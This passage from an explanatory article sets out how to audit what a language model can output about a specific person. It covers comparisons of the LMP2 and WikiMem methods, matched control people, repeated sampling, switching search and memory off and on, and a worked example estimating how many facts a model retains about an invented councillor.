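| Medical condition | 9 | 0% |
| Phone number | 4 | 0% |

GPT-4o did well on facts that are easy to guess and badly on the rest. According to the paper's summary, GPT-4o generated 11 of the 50 features with at least 60% accuracy. One of the 11 is the number of people the participant had killed, which it got right for seven of eight people. Another is awards received, which only three people checked.

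Staufer and Morehouse doubt that guessing explains the results, because GPT-4o also did well on less common traits such as blue eyes. But the prompts included the first two letters of the true answer, and a model can complete "eye color is bl" as "blue" for anyone. The random beginnings never contain two consonants in a row, so "bl" could appear only when it began a true answer. Staufer and Morehouse do subtract the probability that the model gives the same answer for "Person", but probability counts for only 5% of the ranking, while how often an answer came up counts for the other 95%. Sending the same two-letter prompts under other people's names would have been a better control.

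Public information alone didn't make the answers accurate. Participants said that their occupation was online in 83% of cases, yet GPT-4o got it right in 7%. (GPT-4o is now several generations old, so a current model might do better.)

A comparison of the two methods is more worrying for anyone who wants to audit an individual. Staufer and Morehouse ran both on Llama 3.1 8B, with 5,478 statements about famous people. WikiMem counted 2,599 as memorized and LMP2 counted 2,931, so the totals look similar. But the methods agreed on only 1,598 of these. Two unrelated methods with the same totals would agree on about 1,390 by chance:

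$$\frac{2{,}599 \times 2{,}931}{5{,}478} \approx 1{,}390$$

For sex or gender, the rates were 6% with WikiMem and 54% with LMP2. A scrambled name may still reveal someone's sex, and WikiMem would subtract that effect, whereas in LMP2 the letters "fe" give away the answer. Two audits could therefore report the same overall rate for a person but disagree about most of the facts.

### Fixing the questions in advance

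Suppose Ines asks an auditor to find out what a chat model can output about her. Before prompting the model, the auditor should write down the facts to test, the correct answers, and which wordings will count as correct. If the auditor instead asked for a profile and looked for true statements in it, some would be true by luck, and the auditor couldn't tell how many to expect. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026), the author checked a machine-generated autobiography against records of her own life. She set the scoring rules before counting errors, because someone auditing her own life might score in favour of the version she prefers.

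For facts that can change, an auditor should record when each was true. If Ines has moved, her old address is no longer correct, but a model that gives it may be showing good evidence of having retained it.

The list also has to include sensitive facts, which people tend to avoid when they choose what to check. In a survey by Staufer and Morehouse, people were most concerned about a model generating their phone number, home or medical condition. But when a separate group used LMP2, fewer than 3% checked their phone number, and fewer than 3% checked a medical condition.

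The auditor needs to ask each question in several wordings and under every name Ines has used, since a model can answer correctly for one name and not for another. If other people share her name, the auditor has to add a detail such as her town. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, warn that such details can also steer a model towards stereotypes. The questions about control people should therefore include the same kind of detail.

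The auditor should also ask each question many times. If Ines's illness appears in 10% of a model's answers, asking once will probably miss it, but asking 20 times gives an 88% chance of seeing it at least once.

The share of correct answers matters, as well as whether the model gave any. An auditor who tries 20 times and counts a single correct answer as a success has to do the same for the controls, or the comparison will exaggerate what the model retains.

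### Choosing people to compare her with

The auditor also needs controls because, as Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues point out, a correct answer alone can't show whether the model memorized the fact, inferred it or guessed it.

Asking a model whether it recognises someone is not a reliable way to find out what it knows about them. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14% to 20% of invented names.

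Good controls for Ines would be real women of about her age, with similar jobs, towns and names, whose details were not in the training data. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) shows how an auditor might find such people. It tested whether models that infer voters' race from their names were recalling voter records. For comparison, it used people who registered after the models' training data ended, and voters in Alabama and South Carolina, whose voter files nobody had posted online. The models did about as well on the recent voters as on those who had registered long before, which suggests they were inferring race rather than recalling it.

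The controls' names also need to match Ines's in token count. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), which tested Polish language models, found that the number of tokens in a name alone separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.68. If Ines's name is much shorter than the controls' names, that could explain part of any difference in their scores.

Invented people are easier to find than real ones, but they have no true eye colour or birthplace to guess. The auditor can instead use them to test the questions, by asking the model Ines's questions under an invented name and counting how often it still gives Ines's answers. Frequent matches would suggest that the questions reveal the answers. An invented name may belong to a real person, so the names need screening. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026)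 describes generating names with ChatGPT, then filtering them with Infini-gram, a tool that counts phrases in large text collections.

When a model has been fine-tuned, the original model can be an even better control. If Ines's hospital fine-tunes a public model on staff records, the auditor can ask the original model the same questions. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the original model as a reference in this way. Any large difference in the answers about Ines probably comes from the hospital's training.

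### Search and memory, off and then on

Switching off web search and product memory limits the model's answers to what it can draw from its weights and the prompt, while switching both on shows what a user of the product could get. The auditor needs both results because a developer can't remove a newspaper's web page by changing the weights. Turning the features on one at a time would show which one supplied an answer.

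A product's memory feature can also contaminate the test. If the auditor asks, "Does Ines Varga have epilepsy?" and the product saves something about the question, a later answer may repeat the auditor's own words. The first round should therefore use a new account with memory off, or the developer's programming interface. But Staufer and Morehouse warn that programming interfaces have fewer safety filters than chat websites, so the answers there may reveal more than ordinary users would see.

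*FORGETMENOT* (2026) describes a way to audit a product's memory. The researchers first look at any list of memories the product displays. They then ask a general question, such as "What do you remember about me?", and a separate question about each attribute. The separate questions can reveal something that the displayed list or the general answer leaves out. The researchers also delete memories and test what the product still discloses.

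Web results change, so the findings of an audit that uses web search apply only to the day it was run. Chen and colleagues recorded the version of each model they used and averaged their results over several runs. A data protection lawyer whom Staufer and Morehouse consulted recommended recording the date, exact model version, prompts and number of requests, so that people could use the results to support an erasure request.

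### Separate scores for strings, facts and inferences

Phone numbers and addresses need exact scoring. LMP2 counts an answer as correct if a program rates its similarity to the truth at 0.60 or more, which is reasonable for matching "doctorate" with "PhD". By this measure, Grok-3 had a precision of 0.91 on famous people's phone numbers. But two different phone numbers may also be similar enough to pass, so this is poor evidence that Grok-3 gave out working ones.

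For a fact such as Ines's diagnosis, the auditor should score the meaning and accept any wording. Inferences need a third score, because removing a document may not prevent them. Ines can help sort the answers, since she may know whether anyone has published a fact. "Epilepsy" could come from the newspaper article, but the fact that she is a nurse isn't in any document.

### Forty facts about a councillor

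This example uses Marta Kovar, an invented town councillor, because Ines appears in too few documents to illustrate a long audit. Local newspapers have covered Kovar for 15 years. She and an auditor list 40 facts about her from those articles and test a model on them with web search and memory off.

The model completes 2 of the 40 facts verbatim when given the opening words of the relevant passages. When the auditor asks about all 40 in new words, the model gets 14 right, including those 2. The auditor also asks the model the same 40 questions about each of 20 matched people who were not in its training data, and scores each answer against that person's facts. The model averages 6 correct answers per person.

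An exact-match metric would report 2 facts. Raw recall would report 14. The excess over guessing is

$$14 - 6 = 8$$

That is the best simple estimate of how many more correct answers the model gives because it trained on text about Marta.

It isn't quite the number of facts the model retains, because the model could have guessed some of those anyway. Suppose that it retains *k* facts and guesses each of the others with the same 15% chance that it had with the controls. Then

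$$14 = k + 0.15\,(40 - k) \quad\Rightarrow\quad k \approx 9.4$$

The estimate of 8 is also uncertain because some people are easier to guess about than others. If each of the 40 guesses had an independent 15% chance of being right, the model would guess between 2 and 10 answers correctly for about 96% of people. Marta's excess could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 12. With only one control person, the average of 6 would also be unreliable, and the range would widen to roughly 1 to 15.

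In practice, guesses aren't independent. A model that correctly guesses someone's nationality from her name will probably guess her native language and country of birth correctly too. The actual spread among the controls is therefore a better guide than the formula. If none of the 20 controls scored 14 or higher, the conformal *p*-value would be 1/21, or just under 0.05, which is reasonable evidence that the model retained something about Marta.

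The auditor still can't tell which eight answers make up the excess. The 14 correct answers don't come with labels, and the average of 6 describes other people. Grouping the facts by how easy they are to guess narrows it down:

| Kind of fact | Facts tested | Correct for Marta | Average correct for controls | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to guess, such as native language | 6 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
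| Harder to guess, such as number of children | 14 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Very hard to guess, such as date of birth | 20 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The four correct answers in the last row are probably facts the model retained, because it never guessed this kind of fact correctly for any control. The other four in the excess are among the remaining ten correct answers, but the auditor can't tell which. If the model correctly says that Marta has two children, it may have learned this from a newspaper or guessed a common number.

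Nor do the 26 other answers show that the model lacks those facts, because a test of recall gives only a lower bound.

### What an outside auditor can't get

Developers rarely publish their training data. An auditor can write a completion test from an article on a newspaper's website, but if the model fails, the article may not have been in the data, or the data may have contained a different version. The auditor also can't be certain that the control people were absent from the data, and any who were present could make Marta's excess too low.

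Rare answers are hard to find when a model returns only text. In the LMP2 tests, GPT-5, Grok-3 and Command A returned only text, while GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 2.0 also returned probabilities for the words they generated. Without probabilities, an auditor has to sample each prompt many times. If an answer appears once in 1,000 attempts on average, the auditor needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. Asking the 40 questions about Marta and each of the 20 controls, in five wordings, takes 4,200 prompts. Sampling each prompt 20 times takes 84,000 requests, and sampling each one 3,000 times takes 12.6 million.

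An auditor should count refusals separately. LMP2 treats them as empty answers, so a model that refuses to discuss someone's health gets the same result as one that has no information about it. If the model refuses many questions, the auditor should report that the test was inconclusive.

Auditors should also count false answers separately. Of the 26 other answers about Marta, 25 might be "I don't know" and one might be an invented fraud conviction. The invented conviction wouldn't change the recall score, but it would harm her reputation. Sometimes only the person concerned can identify a falsehood. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, the author had to judge claims about her own medical treatment, and found them false.

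An audit also creates a privacy risk. Marta has to give the auditor 40 facts, perhaps including some she most wants to keep private, and 20 control people have to supply another 800 between them. Everyone should consent, and the auditor should delete the answers afterwards. If the developer has released the model's weights, the auditor can run the whole test on a private computer.

With a closed model, the developer receives every prompt. LMP2 keeps the full answers in the user's browser, but the developer still gets the person's name and the first two characters of each true answer. An open question such as "What illness does Ines Varga have?" reveals less than "Does Ines Varga have epilepsy?", and the auditor can score the replies offline. The auditor should start with open questions and ask the model to confirm a specific fact only if Ines agrees.

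A stalker could use the same tool. LMP2 requires users to agree not to look up other people, which is weak protection. An audit service could ask for proof of identity, as Google does when someone asks it to remove search results, but it would then have to store or check another document about Ines.
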